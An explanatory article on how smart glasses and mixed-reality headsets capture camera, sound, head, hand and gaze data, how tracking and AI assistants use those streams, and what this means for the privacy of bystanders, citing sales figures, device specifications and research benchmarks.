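# Egocentric sensing for AI assistants: camera, sound, head, hand and gaze data, and the privacy of the people recorded

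## What wearable assistants record, and who is recorded

Many smart glasses and mixed-reality headsets now come with an AI assistant that answers spoken questions and can use the device's camera, microphones and motion sensors to do so. The wearer can ask about a street sign, a plant or a broken tap without taking out a phone. The same sensors also record people nearby.

When someone asks a wearable assistant a question, the device can also record other people. For example, a woman wearing camera glasses in a shared kitchen holds up an unlabelled jar and asks, "What is this?" Behind the jar, her flatmate is cooking, with his brother on speakerphone. The cook's daughter is doing her sums aloud, out of the camera's view. A box of tablets on the worktop bears the name of another flatmate, who is at work. The glasses can film the cook and the name on the tablets, and record the voices of the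 wearer, the brother and the daughter.

According to *Smart glasses* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority, the AI system switches on the sensors that a wearer's question calls for: the camera if she wants a description of the scene, or the microphone if she wants a translation of what someone nearby is saying. In some models, a low-power chip checks the sound for a wake word and reads the motion sensors all the time, while the main processor sleeps (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, 2026). Data on the wearer's hands and eyes can help the software interpret a question. If she asks about "this" while looking at a jar in a kitchen, the picture may contain dozens of objects, and software that also has the position of her hand or the direction of her gaze is more likely to identify the jar.

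Recordings of this kind are *egocentric*, meaning that a device on the head or body makes them from the wearer's point of view. They consist of *streams*, which are continuous, time-stamped sequences of data. A *raw stream* holds what a sensor measures, such as an image or a sound wave, and a *derived stream* holds what software computes from it. The *wearer* is the person wearing the device. A *bystander* is anyone else the device records, including family members and colleagues as well as strangers. An assistant could use all of the following to answer the question about the jar, though few devices have every one.

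| Stream | Raw or derived | What it holds in the kitchen | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Raw | The question, the phone call, the sums | Everyone in earshot, and the caller |
| Colour images | Raw | The jar, the wearer's hand, the cook, the box of tablets | Wearer, cook, absent flatmate |
| Depth | Raw | The distance to each surface in view | Anyone in view |
| Acceleration and rotation | Raw | Movements of the head | Wearer |
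| Eye images | Raw | Close-up film of the eyes | Wearer |
| Transcript | Derived from sound | The words of the question, possibly other people's words | Everyone in earshot, and the caller |
| Head pose | Derived from images and motion | Where the wearer stands and which way she faces | Wearer |
| Hand pose | Derived from images | The position of each finger joint around the jar | Wearer |
| Gaze | Derived from eye images | What she is looking at, and what she looked at before | Wearer, and anyone she looks at |
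| Room map | Derived from images, depth and motion | Walls, furniture, doorways | The household |

A device may delete raw recordings but keep the data it derived from them. For example, it may delete video of the wearer's eyes within moments but keep the gaze direction it computed from that video. A manufacturer's promise never to store eye images therefore does not cover gaze data.

### Three kinds of device

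*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes smart glasses as having an ordinary-looking frame with built-in sensors, some computing power or a connection to a phone or the cloud, a design fit for wearing in public, and a clear view of the world. Camera glasses such as the Ray-Ban Meta fit that description. Their sensing is fairly limited, covering colour images, sound and head motion. Yuan and colleagues list twelve representative products released between 2023 and 2026. All twelve have at least three microphones. Eleven have a camera of between 8 and 16 megapixels, and the maker of the twelfth has published no figure. Only three offer what the survey calls spatial awareness, the ability to work out the layout of the surroundings. Half have no display and answer through small speakers near the ear. Hand data may come from a separate wristband that detects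 finger gestures, as with the Meta Ray-Ban Display.

Mixed-reality headsets cover the eyes, film the room and show it to the wearer on internal screens with digital objects added. Examples include Meta's Quest 3 and Samsung's Galaxy XR, whose launch Ganesan (2025) reported. To keep a virtual chessboard still on a real table, a headset must continuously track its own position and map the room. Its outward cameras therefore run for as long as the wearer uses it in this way, even when nobody is asking the assistant anything. Headsets usually track the hands as well, and some, including the Galaxy XR, film the eyes. In the kitchen, a headset could supply the data for nearly every row of the table. However, people mostly wear headsets indoors, so the bystanders are mostly people they live or work with.

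Research glasses, the best known of which are Meta's Project Aria, are built to collect data for scientists. They record gaze, head motion, sound and several camera views together, and they give researchers access to raw data that is often inaccessible on consumer products. Gao and colleagues also count Microsoft's HoloLens and the Magic Leap headsets as research platforms, since laboratories use them to study sensing that lighter glasses may one day include. A study of gaze data from research glasses shows what such data can reveal, but the result does not apply to Ray-Ban Metas, which have no cameras pointing at the eyes.

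### From Google Glass to the glasses of 2026

Yuan and colleagues date the pioneering stage of smart glasses to 2010–2015, when Google (with Google Glass) and the American company Vuzix tried to fit most of a smartphone's functions into a light frame. The hardware was too limited and the apps too few for the idea to spread. Between 2016 and 2023, manufacturers specialised in camera glasses, see-through displays or audio glasses with a voice assistant. Meta and EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban, released the camera glasses Ray-Ban Stories in 2021 and the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses in 2023.

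The main change after 2023 was in the software. Multimodal models, which take in images and sound as well as text, could answer a question about a photograph the wearer had just taken, so a camera previously used to record holidays became an input for an assistant. Companies including Xiaomi, Huawei and Snap have since released their own glasses.

Sales followed with some delay. EssilorLuxottica sold two million Ray-Ban Metas between late 2023 and February 2025, according to Road to VR's *Meta Sold Over 7 Million Smart Glasses Last Year*. In 2025 alone, it sold more than seven million AI glasses, according to its *Q4/Full Year 2025 Results* (2026). The market researcher Omdia put worldwide shipments that year at 8.7 million, 7.4 million of them Meta's, as the Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) gives 4.2 million for the first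 half of 2026, up 127% on a year earlier. Meta shipped 3.4 million of those, or 81.3%, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Omdia calls the 4.2 million a record, but its own numbers imply almost seven million in the second half of 2025, so it must mean a record for a first half, unless it has revised its earlier count.

Counterpoint Research, another tracking firm, reports that shipments rose 263% in the same half-year, about double Omdia's rate (Tang, 2026, *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*). The two firms define the category differently, so their figures should not be mixed, but both find that Meta dominates. In Counterpoint's count, 96% of the AI glasses shipped had no display, and Meta made 94% of those (Horne, 2026, *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*), so the device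 a bystander is most likely to meet is a pair of Meta glasses without a display.

Sales of smart glasses show signs of slowing. EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reports that wearables revenue grew 20% in the third quarter at constant exchange rates, a category that also includes the company's Nuance Audio hearing glasses. *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters article published by KSL in October 2026, reports that sales of Ray-Ban Metas had slowed compared with earlier in the year.

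Fewer headsets are shipped than AI glasses. According to Omdia figures in MacTech (2026), shipments of extended-reality headwear fell 38.7% in the first half of 2026, to 1.9 million. About a quarter were display glasses, which leaves about 1.4 million headsets, or one for every three pairs of AI glasses.

The next major smart glasses, developed jointly by Google and Samsung, go on sale on 10 December 2026. The eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster make the frames, and the "Google glasses" and "Samsung glasses" in the news are the same product. Samsung (2026) presented them in London in July. American buyers can choose either brand, but South Korean buyers can only get Gentle Monster, according to the Japanese news site ケータイ Watch's *サムスン、Gemini搭載スマートグラスを12月10日に米国・韓国で発売* (2026). Prices start at $395 for Warby Parker and $449 for Gentle Monster, according to a November 2026 CNN report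 on KSL, *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*. CNN's reporter asked Google's assistant, Gemini, for a mocktail recipe based on ingredients on a table, a request similar to the kitchen question.

### Capture, inference and disclosure

Arguments about these devices often fail to distinguish what a device captures, what someone infers from the data, and who receives it. *Capture* here means everything a sensor measures, even if the device deletes it a second later. *Inference* is any conclusion that software or a person draws from the data. *Disclosure* means passing raw data or conclusions to anyone other than the wearer, such as the manufacturer, its contractors, an app developer, or the wearer's friends.

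In the kitchen, the camera captures a box of tablets. Software or a human viewer could infer from the name of the medicine that the absent flatmate has epilepsy. If the picture goes to a company's servers, the company has received it even if nobody makes that inference. Capture, inference and transmission can each happen to a different extent. The cook's face may appear in a photograph that never leaves the wearer's phone, while the absent flatmate, whose face the camera never captured, has more sensitive information revealed.

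Google's new glasses show why it helps to keep the three separate. KSL reports that when the wearer asks Gemini a question through the camera, software redacts the faces of people nearby before Gemini receives the image, while faces remain visible in photographs and videos the wearer saves. The article also describes this feature as stopping the glasses from capturing faces, but in the sense used here, the camera captures them in either case. The redaction limits what Gemini receives and so what it can infer. This is useful, but it does not protect bystanders who are worried about the wearer's saved photographs.

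Meta's glasses illustrate two privacy risks: disclosure of recordings and inference from them. iDrop News' *The Price of Privacy*, relaying the work of Swedish newspapers, describes employees of a Meta subcontractor in Nairobi who watch and label videos from customers' glasses to train later versions of the product. Several told the newspapers about clips that showed bathroom visits and sex. The harm in this case came from strangers watching the footage. Meta's reported plan for face recognition, known inside the company as "Name Tag", would instead use software to match faces the camera already films to names, so that the wearer could identify strangers. Shahram Izadi, who leads Google's work on such devices, told CNN that Google has no plans to add face recognition to its glasses.

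### Why a worn camera differs from a phone

One reason CNIL treats camera glasses differently from phones is that a person has to take out a phone and point it to film. The phone films only what its user shows it, while glasses film whatever the wearer looks at. Camera glasses also look like ordinary glasses, so people nearby may not know that there is a camera. In CNIL's view, recording lights help only at short range, and for some uses there is no light.

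People look at the person they are talking to, so a camera worn at eye level tends to record that person's face from the front, at conversational distance. Holding up a phone to get the same picture would interrupt the conversation.

The usual reply is that phones and security cameras already record people everywhere. It is a serious reply. A phone can record sound from inside a pocket, and a determined person can film with one unnoticed. Shops, stations and doorbells film passers-by without asking each of them. Camera glasses generally do have a recording light, which most phones lack, and a few million pairs a year is a small number beside the billions of phones in use. EssilorLuxottica takes a related position: a spokesperson told Reuters, as EconoTimes reports, that rules should apply consistently across technologies. (Consistency could equally mean stricter rules for phones.)

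The reply answers the claim that glasses make secret recording possible for the first time, but it is weaker against two other claims, one about place and one about intention. On place, CNIL contrasts fixed security cameras, which are identifiable and legally supervised, with mobile cameras that could turn up in any home, changing room or doctor's surgery. Most kitchens have no security camera, and a private wearer at home may fall under the exemption for household activity in EU data protection law. On intention, someone who secretly films a flatmate with a phone means to film them, whereas the woman with the jar only wanted to know what was in it and recorded four other people incidentally. If assistants become useful enough for people to ask such questions all day, this kind of incidental recording will increase.

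It is less clear how much this should worry people. In an online survey of 2,128 French adults that CNIL ran in January 2026, 67% thought that smart glasses posed a risk to privacy. This result measures opinion, and without the same question about phones, it doesn't show whether people think glasses are worse. CNIL's larger concern is a prediction that people will start to censor themselves if they can never rule out being recorded.

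CNIL advises wearers to switch off their glasses wherever they would be asked to switch off their phones. This advice is clear in a cinema, but it doesn't protect someone cooking in a shared kitchen, where nobody asks people to switch off their phones.

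## The sensors, and how their signals become head, hand and gaze tracking

A device's sensors determine whether an assistant can use the direction of the wearer's gaze or the distance to a jar in her hand. The main sensors are colour cameras, grayscale tracking cameras, depth cameras, infrared eye cameras, motion sensors, microphones and, on the wrist, muscle sensors. Software has to compute head pose, hand pose and gaze direction because none of these sensors measures them directly. It often combines sensors with different weaknesses.

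### Cameras that face the room

A colour or RGB camera measures the red, green and blue light that reaches each pixel. Assistants use its images to read labels and recognise objects, which takes more detail than the other cameras provide. On Aria Gen 2, Meta's latest research glasses, the colour camera has 12 megapixels and covers 133 degrees from side to side, according to Meta's *Hardware Specification*, so it captures someone standing 60 degrees to the wearer's left. Its rolling shutter reads the image row by row, which makes straight edges lean if the head turns quickly. Dim light adds blur and noise. A single picture also doesn't show what the wearer saw earlier. Gao and colleagues describe GazePointAR, a prototype assistant that could not work out which object its wearer meant when they referred to one they had seen earlier.

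Grayscale tracking cameras record only brightness, at low resolution, and use less power. Aria Gen 2 has four, each with 512 × 512 pixels. Their global shutter records every pixel at the same instant, so head movement does not bend the image. The brightest light they can measure is more than 300,000 times the darkest, up from about 3,000 times in the first Aria glasses, which is enough to capture a sunlit window and a dark cupboard in one frame. *Project Aria* (2023), the paper on the first generation, describes glasses built for machine perception rather than for pictures that people will look at. Bystanders still appear in these images, and a face a metre away is nearly 40 pixels wide, assuming evenly spaced pixels.

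A time-of-flight depth camera sends out infrared light and measures the delay before the reflection returns. Light covers a metre in about three billionths of a second, so many of these cameras do not time a single flash. They make the light's brightness rise and fall at a fixed frequency *f* and measure how far the returning wave lags behind the outgoing one. If the lag is φ radians and *c* is the speed of light, the distance is

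*d* = *c*φ / 4π*f*

After a full cycle the lag starts again from zero, so the readings repeat every *c*/2*f* metres. *HoloAssist*, by Wang, Kwon and colleagues, recorded people doing practical tasks while wearing a HoloLens 2. The headset used a depth mode whose readings repeat every metre, so a cupboard 1.3 metres away can read as 0.3 metres. This matters little for tracking hands, which are usually closer than a metre. Glass, mirrors and very dark surfaces also cause errors, and infrared light from the sun can drown out the signal.

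Two ordinary cameras can also measure depth. A nearby jar shifts more between the left and right images than the wall behind it, and software converts the shift into distance. This fails on blank surfaces, which have no details to match between the images. Gao and colleagues count Aria among the platforms with eye-tracking and depth cameras, but Meta's specification for Aria Gen 2 lists no depth camera. It describes a pair of front-facing grayscale cameras whose images other computers can use to reconstruct depth later.

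### Head pose and the room map

An inertial measurement unit, or IMU, contains accelerometers, which measure acceleration along three axes, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation about them. It works in the dark and produces hundreds of readings a second. Software can add up the gyroscope's readings to find which way the head has turned. To find position, it must subtract gravity from the accelerometer's readings and add up the result twice, first to get speed and then distance, so small errors grow quickly. A constant error of *e* in the acceleration makes the position wrong by ½*et*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, makes it wrong by half a centimetre after one second and 18 metres after a minute.

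Cameras have the opposite weakness. Shelves and tiles stay put, so they give a fixed reference, but images arrive less often and blur when the head moves fast. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) combines the two. Lee, Alan and colleagues, who work at Meta, outline the method in *Full System Architecture Modeling for Wearable Egocentric Contextual AI* (2025). In their model of Aria Gen 2, the tracking cameras take 30 images a second and the IMU takes 800 readings, so about 27 readings fall between one image and the next. A typical system then works as follows:

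1. From those readings, the software predicts how far the head has moved and turned since the last image.
2. It picks out small, distinctive patches in the new image, such as the corner of a shelf, and matches them with patches in earlier images.
3. It compares where each patch appears with where the prediction would place it. It then adjusts the head pose, and the estimated positions of the patches in the room, to make the differences as small as possible.
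4. It adds the patches to a map. When the wearer comes back to a place already on the map, the software recognises the patches there and corrects the drift that has built up.

The third step is usually a least-squares problem. The software looks for the head poses *T* and patch positions *X* that minimise

Σ‖*z* − π(*T*, *X*)‖² + Σ‖*r*‖²

Here *z* is the place in the image where the camera recorded a patch, and π(*T*, *X*) is where the patch would appear if the head had pose *T* and it lay at *X*. *r* is the disagreement between the estimated head movement and the IMU readings. Real systems give more weight to the more reliable measurements.

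The result is a head pose with six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for rotation. Lee and colleagues say an assistant needs accuracy of millimetres to centimetres, which satellite positioning typically cannot provide. Tracking gets worse in the dark, in front of a bare wall, and when most of the view is moving, as in a crowd. Some devices run only the tracking part, known as visual-inertial odometry, and keep no lasting map. A basic SLAM map stores points rather than photographs, but software can reconstruct much of a room from enough points.

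### How corneal reflections give a gaze direction

The outward cameras show what is in front of the wearer but not where she is looking, so a device typically films her eyes too. Aria Gen 2 has one 400 × 400 pixel infrared camera and eight infrared LEDs for each eye. The LEDs' light is invisible to people and keeps the image usable in a dark room.

The cornea, the clear front of the eye, acts as a small curved mirror, and each LED produces a bright spot on it. The software calculates the centre of the cornea's curve from these spots and the known positions of the LEDs and camera. It also finds the centre of the pupil. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to the spots, and a line from the centre of the cornea's curve through the centre of the pupil gives the direction the eyeball points.

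A person's line of sight differs from that line by about five degrees, because the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision, lies slightly to one side of it. The exact angle varies from person to person, so during calibration the wearer looks at several targets at known positions, and the software computes the correction that best fits her eyes. It can then combine the corrected direction with the head pose to draw her line of sight into the room. The first object on it is probably the one she is looking at. If the device tracks both eyes, the software can also estimate the object's distance from the point where the two lines of sight meet.

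An error of two degrees in gaze direction moves the estimated point by 3.5 centimetres at one metre and by 7 centimetres at two. That is accurate enough to pick out a jar on an empty worktop, but the system may select the wrong jar on a crowded shelf. Eyelids and eyelashes can hide the pupil or the reflections, and eyes differ in shape. If the glasses slip down the nose, the old calibration may no longer fit. Gao and colleagues describe keeping the calibration valid each time the glasses are worn as a recurring challenge.

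The recording rate matters too, because the eyes jump between points in a few hundredths of a second. *Evaluating Cross-Subject and Cross-Device Consistency in Visual Fixation Prediction* (2025) reports that the first Aria glasses record up to 90 images a second and are less accurate than professional eye trackers, which record up to 1,000 and cost up to €20,000. At 90 images a second, the glasses capture about three images of a jump that lasts 30 milliseconds.

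The eye cameras measure more than gaze direction. Meta's *Inside Aria Gen 2* lists blinks and pupil diameter among the outputs, and these can support inferences about the wearer beyond where they are looking. Gaze tracking does not always need a camera. Gao and colleagues describe research systems that estimate gaze from sound or radio waves reflected near the eyes, and others that use electrodes to measure voltage changes as the eye rotates.

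### Hands, from images and from muscles

Hand-tracking software first searches the images from the outward cameras for regions that contain a hand. A neural network, trained on many images of hands with known joint positions, then marks the joints in each region. If two cameras film the same hand, the software can use the difference between their views to calculate how far away each joint is. With one camera, it has to rely on the usual proportions of a hand or on a depth image. Many systems then fit a jointed hand model with fixed bone lengths to the marked joints, which rules out impossible positions, and use the last result to predict where the hand will be in the next image.

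The HoloAssist recordings contain 26 joints for each hand. A 4 × 4 matrix describes each joint, with nine numbers for its rotation, three for its position and four that never change. Aria Gen 2 gives hand poses relative to the glasses. To place a hand in the room, software must combine the hand pose with the head pose, so an error in head tracking becomes an error in the hand's position.

Hand tracking usually fails because the camera can't film a finger that is behind another finger or behind a jar the hand is holding, so the software guesses where the finger is. Hands resting in the lap may be outside the camera's view altogether. Hand tracking still fails in new products. Bell (2026), in *Snap Specs review*, called the failures "incredibly frustrating" on augmented-reality glasses that cost more than $2,000.

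A wristband can detect hand gestures without filming the hand. Electrodes on the skin measure the small voltages that muscles produce when they contract, a technique called electromyography (EMG). Software trained on examples then matches voltage patterns to gestures such as a pinch. Meta supplies one such band, the Neural Band, with its Ray-Ban Display glasses. EMG can pick up very small movements, and it records only the wearer. However, muscle signals do not show where the hand is in the room, so they can register a pinch but not which jar the wearer means. A loose band also gives a poorer signal.

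### Microphone arrays

A microphone measures changes in air pressure, typically 48,000 times a second in the devices described here. Several microphones at different points on the frame also give the direction of a sound. If two are 14 centimetres apart, a voice from one side reaches the nearer one about 0.4 milliseconds earlier, a difference of about 20 measurements. In beamforming, software lines up the recordings for one direction and adds them together, which strengthens a voice from that direction and weakens other sounds.

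Aria Gen 2 has seven ordinary microphones and an eighth in the nose pad, which picks up vibrations from the wearer's speech. In Meta's wind-tunnel test, the nose-pad microphone isolated the wearer's voice while the others recorded mostly wind. After recording, a lightweight program checks the sound for speech, and a larger one transcribes it only if there is any.

Overlapping voices remain difficult. Gao and colleagues report that, in one experiment, separating the voices before transcribing them improved recognition of the wearer but worsened recognition of her conversation partner. Combining the separated voices with beamformed sound improved the overall result. The microphones pick up the brother on speakerphone and the child doing sums before any software selects the wearer's voice, so the device still captures bystanders even though beamforming limits what the assistant uses.

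Loudspeakers and microphones can also work as motion sensors. In PoseSonic, a research system, speakers on the glasses emit a known signal, and software estimates the positions of the wearer's upper-body joints from the echoes.

### How much data each stream contains

The HoloAssist supplement lists the format and rate of every stream recorded from the HoloLens 2, which makes it possible to compare their sizes before compression. A colour image has 896 × 504 pixels with three colour values each. At one byte per value and 29.5 images a second, the calculation is

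896 × 504 × 3 × 29.5 ≈ 40 million bytes a second

A gaze sample consists of six numbers, three for the starting point of the line and three for its direction. At four bytes per number and 30.7 samples a second, it is

6 × 4 × 30.7 ≈ 740 bytes a second

The table applies the same method to the other streams, with two bytes per depth pixel and four bytes for every other number.

| Stream | One sample | Samples a second | Uncompressed size per second |
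|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 896 × 504 pixels, three colours | 29.5 | 40 MB |
| Depth images | 504 × 504 pixels | 32.4 | 16.5 MB |
| Sound | One number | 48,000 | 192 kB |
| Hand poses | 52 matrices of 16 numbers | 43.2 | 144 kB |
| Gyroscope | Three numbers | 6,400 | 77 kB |
| Accelerometer | Three numbers | 1,100 | 13 kB |
| Head pose | One matrix of 16 numbers | 17.2 | 1.1 kB |
| Gaze | Six numbers | 30.7 | 0.74 kB |

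One second of uncompressed colour video takes up as much space as 15 hours of gaze data. With the ten-to-one compression that Lee and colleagues assume for camera data, the video would still be more than 5,000 times larger than gaze data of the same duration.

The size of a recording is a poor guide to how sensitive it is. An hour of uncompressed video of a blank wall takes up 144 GB and reveals almost nothing, while the name of the medicine on the box in the kitchen takes up about a dozen bytes. A transcript of someone talking at 150 words a minute needs only about 15 bytes a second, far less than the gaze stream, and it could contain everything the brother said on the phone. Small streams are also easy to send and store. A year of gaze data, at 15 hours a day, comes to about 14.5 GB and would fit on an ordinary phone.

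The streams run at different rates, so anyone using them together has to match them by time. The released HoloAssist (2023) dataset aligns the other streams with the colour video, according to its documentation. Each type of data still has its own files, so deleting the video would leave the gaze and hand data intact.

### What different devices can sense

The table below compares six devices, all of which contain motion sensors. The newest is Snap's SPECS, augmented-reality glasses that began shipping on 3 December. Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026) lists a price of $2,195 and a weight of 132 or 136 grams, depending on size.

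| Device | Colour cameras | Tracking cameras | Depth | Eye cameras | Hands | Microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoloLens 2 | One | Yes, grayscale | Time-of-flight camera | Yes | From images | Array |
| Aria Gen 2 | One | Four, grayscale | Computed later from paired images | Two | From images | Seven, plus one in the nose pad |
| Apple Vision Pro | Two | Six | Lidar scanner and depth camera | Four | From images | Six |
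| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2) | One | None | None | None | None | Five or six |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | One | None | None | None | From the wristband | Six |
| Snap SPECS | Two | Two, infrared | No depth camera listed | None listed | From images | Six |

The list of cameras on SPECS comes from iGeeksBlog's *Snap launches “Specs,” a new pair of AI-powered AR glasses*. Sources disagree on how many microphones the second-generation Ray-Ban Metas have. Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2)* lists five, two in each arm and one near the nose pad, while VR & AR Wiki's *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2)* lists six.

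Many camera glasses on sale, including the Meta models that most bystanders are likely to encounter, have neither eye tracking nor a depth camera. Their colour images and sound can still reveal a great deal about other people. Eye tracking and a depth camera would mostly add data about the wearer and the layout of the room. In September 2026, Meta also announced audio-only glasses and a third generation of Ray-Ban Metas (Schoon, 2026, *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs*).

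### Battery and heat

Running every sensor all day would take more energy than a comfortable pair of glasses can hold. Lee and colleagues work out the limit from weight. Plastic frames weigh 20 to 30 grams, and they estimate that electronics can add about as much again before the glasses become uncomfortable. If 10 grams of that goes to the battery, it can store about 3 watt-hours, enough to power the whole device at an average of 0.2 watts for 15 waking hours. Actual batteries can be much smaller. Yuan and colleagues list 160 milliamp-hours for the 2023 Ray-Ban Metas, or about 0.6 watt-hours at a typical battery voltage, which would last three hours at 0.2 watts.

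A larger battery is only a partial answer because of heat. Nearly all the power that electronics draw turns into heat, and glasses rest against the skin and have little surface area to release it. Some manufacturers move the computing off the head. Magic Leap's headsets, for example, use a computing pack worn on the hip.

Sending data and processing it on the glasses both use a lot of power. Lee and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of Aria Gen 2. Tracking the hands on the glasses cut total power by 14%, because the device no longer had to transmit the hand-tracking images. Tracking both the head and the hands there cut it by 22%, since the two tasks share cameras. Speech recognition on the glasses raised power by 7%, because sending compressed sound already takes little power. Colour images went to a server in every version they tested, because the models that recognise objects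 were too large for the glasses. Saving power therefore favours keeping the tracking images on the device and sending out the sound and colour images, which are the streams most likely to contain recognisable bystanders.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how moving everything except object recognition onto the glasses changes total power use. Its text reports an increase of about 20%, but a caption reports a decrease of 16%. The decrease fits the separate results better, since a 22% saving for head and hand tracking, no change for eye tracking and an extra 7% for speech add up to a saving of about 15%. Sending all the data off the glasses still used far more than 0.2 watts. Power use is spread across many components, so even if the two that use the most used almost nothing, the battery would last only about 1.6 times as long.

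Another way to save power is to keep the camera off until a sound triggers it. *EgoTrigger* (2025) tested this on a prototype built from a small Raspberry Pi computer, a camera and a microphone. The camera drew 0.60 watts when always on, and the microphone drew 0.17. Triggering the camera by sound reduced the whole system's average power by 17.3%, from 4.97 to 4.11 watts. Commercial glasses have more efficient parts, so these wattages do not apply to them. The method takes fewer pictures of people nearby, but the microphone must always stay on.

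Products on sale reflect these limits. The 2023 Ray-Ban Metas record video clips of up to 60 seconds and the second generation up to three minutes, according to VR & AR Wiki. Snap advertises up to four hours of mixed use for SPECS, but continuous augmented reality drains the battery in nearly an hour, according to GeekRadar's *Snap SPECS start shipping. Continuous AR lasts about an hour* (2026). Short battery life gives bystanders some incidental protection from constant filming for now, but that protection is already weakening. Meta's *INTRODUCING ARIA GEN 2 GLASSES* lists a battery life of one to two hours for the 2020 research glasses and six to eight for their 2025 successor.

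## What an assistant can do with these streams

An assistant's model processes only part of what the sensors measure, even when longer battery life lets glasses record for more of the day. Software picks some of the images and sound, sometimes adds hand or gaze data, and sends them to a multimodal model with the wearer's question. The assistant can answer only if that selection contains the answer and the model can find it.

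### HoloAssist, with a person as the assistant

In HoloAssist, Wang and colleagues had people play the assistant to find out what a good one would do. Their 222 participants formed 350 pairs. One person in each pair wore a HoloLens 2 headset and did one of 20 tasks, such as changing a camera battery or assembling IKEA furniture. The other, the instructor, watched the live video on a laptop and gave spoken advice. The 166 hours of recordings contain seven streams, including hand pose and gaze.

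The instructors interrupted within five seconds when a mistake would block the next step, such as a game controller inserted wrongly. They often let people sort out a dropped screw. Their advice depended on the scene, with phrases such as "just at the right of the lens", so an assistant that could not see the camera would have trouble interpreting it.

Besides testing whether models could name the wearer's actions, the researchers set three new tests:

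- Mistake detection: from the recording of the current step, decide whether the latest small action was correct. About 6% were mistakes.
- Intervention prediction: from the last one, three or five seconds before the instructor spoke, predict whether the instructor would correct a mistake, give the next instruction or confirm an action.
- Hand forecasting: from three seconds of data, predict where the hand joints will be up to 1.5 seconds later.

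The table shows how the results changed with the input. A dash marks a combination without a published result.

| Test | Colour images | Hands | Colour and hands | Colour, hands and gaze | Colour, hands, gaze and head pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming small actions, model pretrained on photographs (% correct) | 34.8 | 20.9 | 35.1 | 35.3 | 34.8 |
| Naming small actions, model trained from scratch (% correct) | 18.8 | 23.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 26.9 |
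| Mistake detection (F-score, higher is better) | 35.1 | 40.2 | 36.2 | 32.1 | – |
| Intervention type (recall, %) | 46.1 | 33.3 | 47.1 | – | 47.8 |
| Hand position after 1.5 seconds (error, cm) | – | 11.25 | – | 11.22 | 11.19 |

Hand data helped a lot when the model had not been pretrained on photographs, but barely helped when it had. Adding head pose made action recognition worse in both cases. The researchers suggest that streams such as depth and head pose may need specialised processing before they help.

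Hand data alone gave the best score for mistake detection, but that score comes from only a tenth of the data. Only 12.5% of the actions flagged by the hands-only model were really mistakes, compared with 15% for random guessing. An assistant built on this model would mostly interrupt people who were doing nothing wrong.

In the paper's text, hand and gaze data improve the precision of intervention prediction by about 35 percentage points over colour images, but in its table the gain is less than one point. The test also gives the model the information that the instructor is about to speak, so it does not measure the harder decision of when to speak.

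In forecasts of hand position half a second ahead, assuming that the hands would stay still gave an error of 9.3 centimetres, lower than that of any trained model. The models did better than this assumption at 1.5 seconds, but their error of 11 centimetres is too large to show someone which button to press.

### Choosing frames and working out what "this" means

Glasses film 24 to 30 images a second. Processing all of them would be slow and expensive, so software usually processes only a sample. *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the sample matters. Twenty people wearing Ray-Ban Metas pointed at objects around them, and the researchers wrote 672 multiple-choice questions about 300 of the clips, each three to eight seconds long.

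Given 32 evenly spaced frames, one model identified the object the wearer meant 66.1% of the time. When researchers gave it only the frame that showed each gesture most clearly, accuracy fell to 61.3%. On questions about colour, shape or material, the single frame raised accuracy from 51.3% to 61.0%. One clear frame may be enough to describe an object, but hand movement helps show which object the wearer means.

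Without special training, GPT-5 identified the object 75.6% of the time but averaged 62.6% across all six types of question. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, averaged 67.5%. Choi and colleagues then gave a smaller model hand data as well. Existing software estimated 21 points on the hand in each frame, and a small neural network turned their coordinates into one token, the unit of data a language model processes. Training on pointing videos had raised this model's accuracy at identifying objects from 66.1% to 68.5%, and the hand tokens raised it to 75.0%. Adding the same coordinates to the prompt as text made almost no difference.

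Ray-Ban Metas have no built-in hand tracking, so this result shows that their ordinary colour video can still be a source of hand data.

An assistant could use gaze to settle the same question when the wearer's hands are full. *IRIS* (2026) describes a system that combines speech, gaze and images in real time to resolve ambiguous questions. Two benchmarks give conflicting results on how much today's general models gain from gaze data.

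*In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving models gaze data: coordinates in the prompt, red circles on the images, and a heat map of where the wearer had looked. The heat map raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's average score from 60.5% to 66.3%. GPT-4o mini improved from 57.0% to 58.8% at best. People scored 83.8%. Many of the questions ask what the wearer looked at, so gaze data may help less with everyday questions.

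*StreamGaze* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) used longer videos, averaging nearly 14 minutes. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 44.6% without gaze data. Adding gaze as coordinates and circles lowered the score to 42.9%, while adding it as a heat map raised the score to 45.4%. The heat map raised scores on questions about the present but lowered them on questions about the past.

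The small Qwen model gained little or nothing from coordinates in either study, while the 72-billion-parameter version gained several points from every method. Larger models may make better use of gaze, but neither study tested the strongest 2026 models with and without it. For now, the evidence for hand data is stronger, and collecting hand data does not require cameras pointed at the wearer's eyes.

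### Remembering earlier events

Some questions depend on things that happened hours or days ago. For *EgoLife*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded six people who shared a house for a week. All six wore Aria glasses for about eight hours a day, which produced roughly 300 hours of video. With help from GPT-4o, annotators prepared 3,000 multiple-choice questions, including "Where are the scissors, and who used them last?" About two-thirds require evidence from more than two hours earlier.

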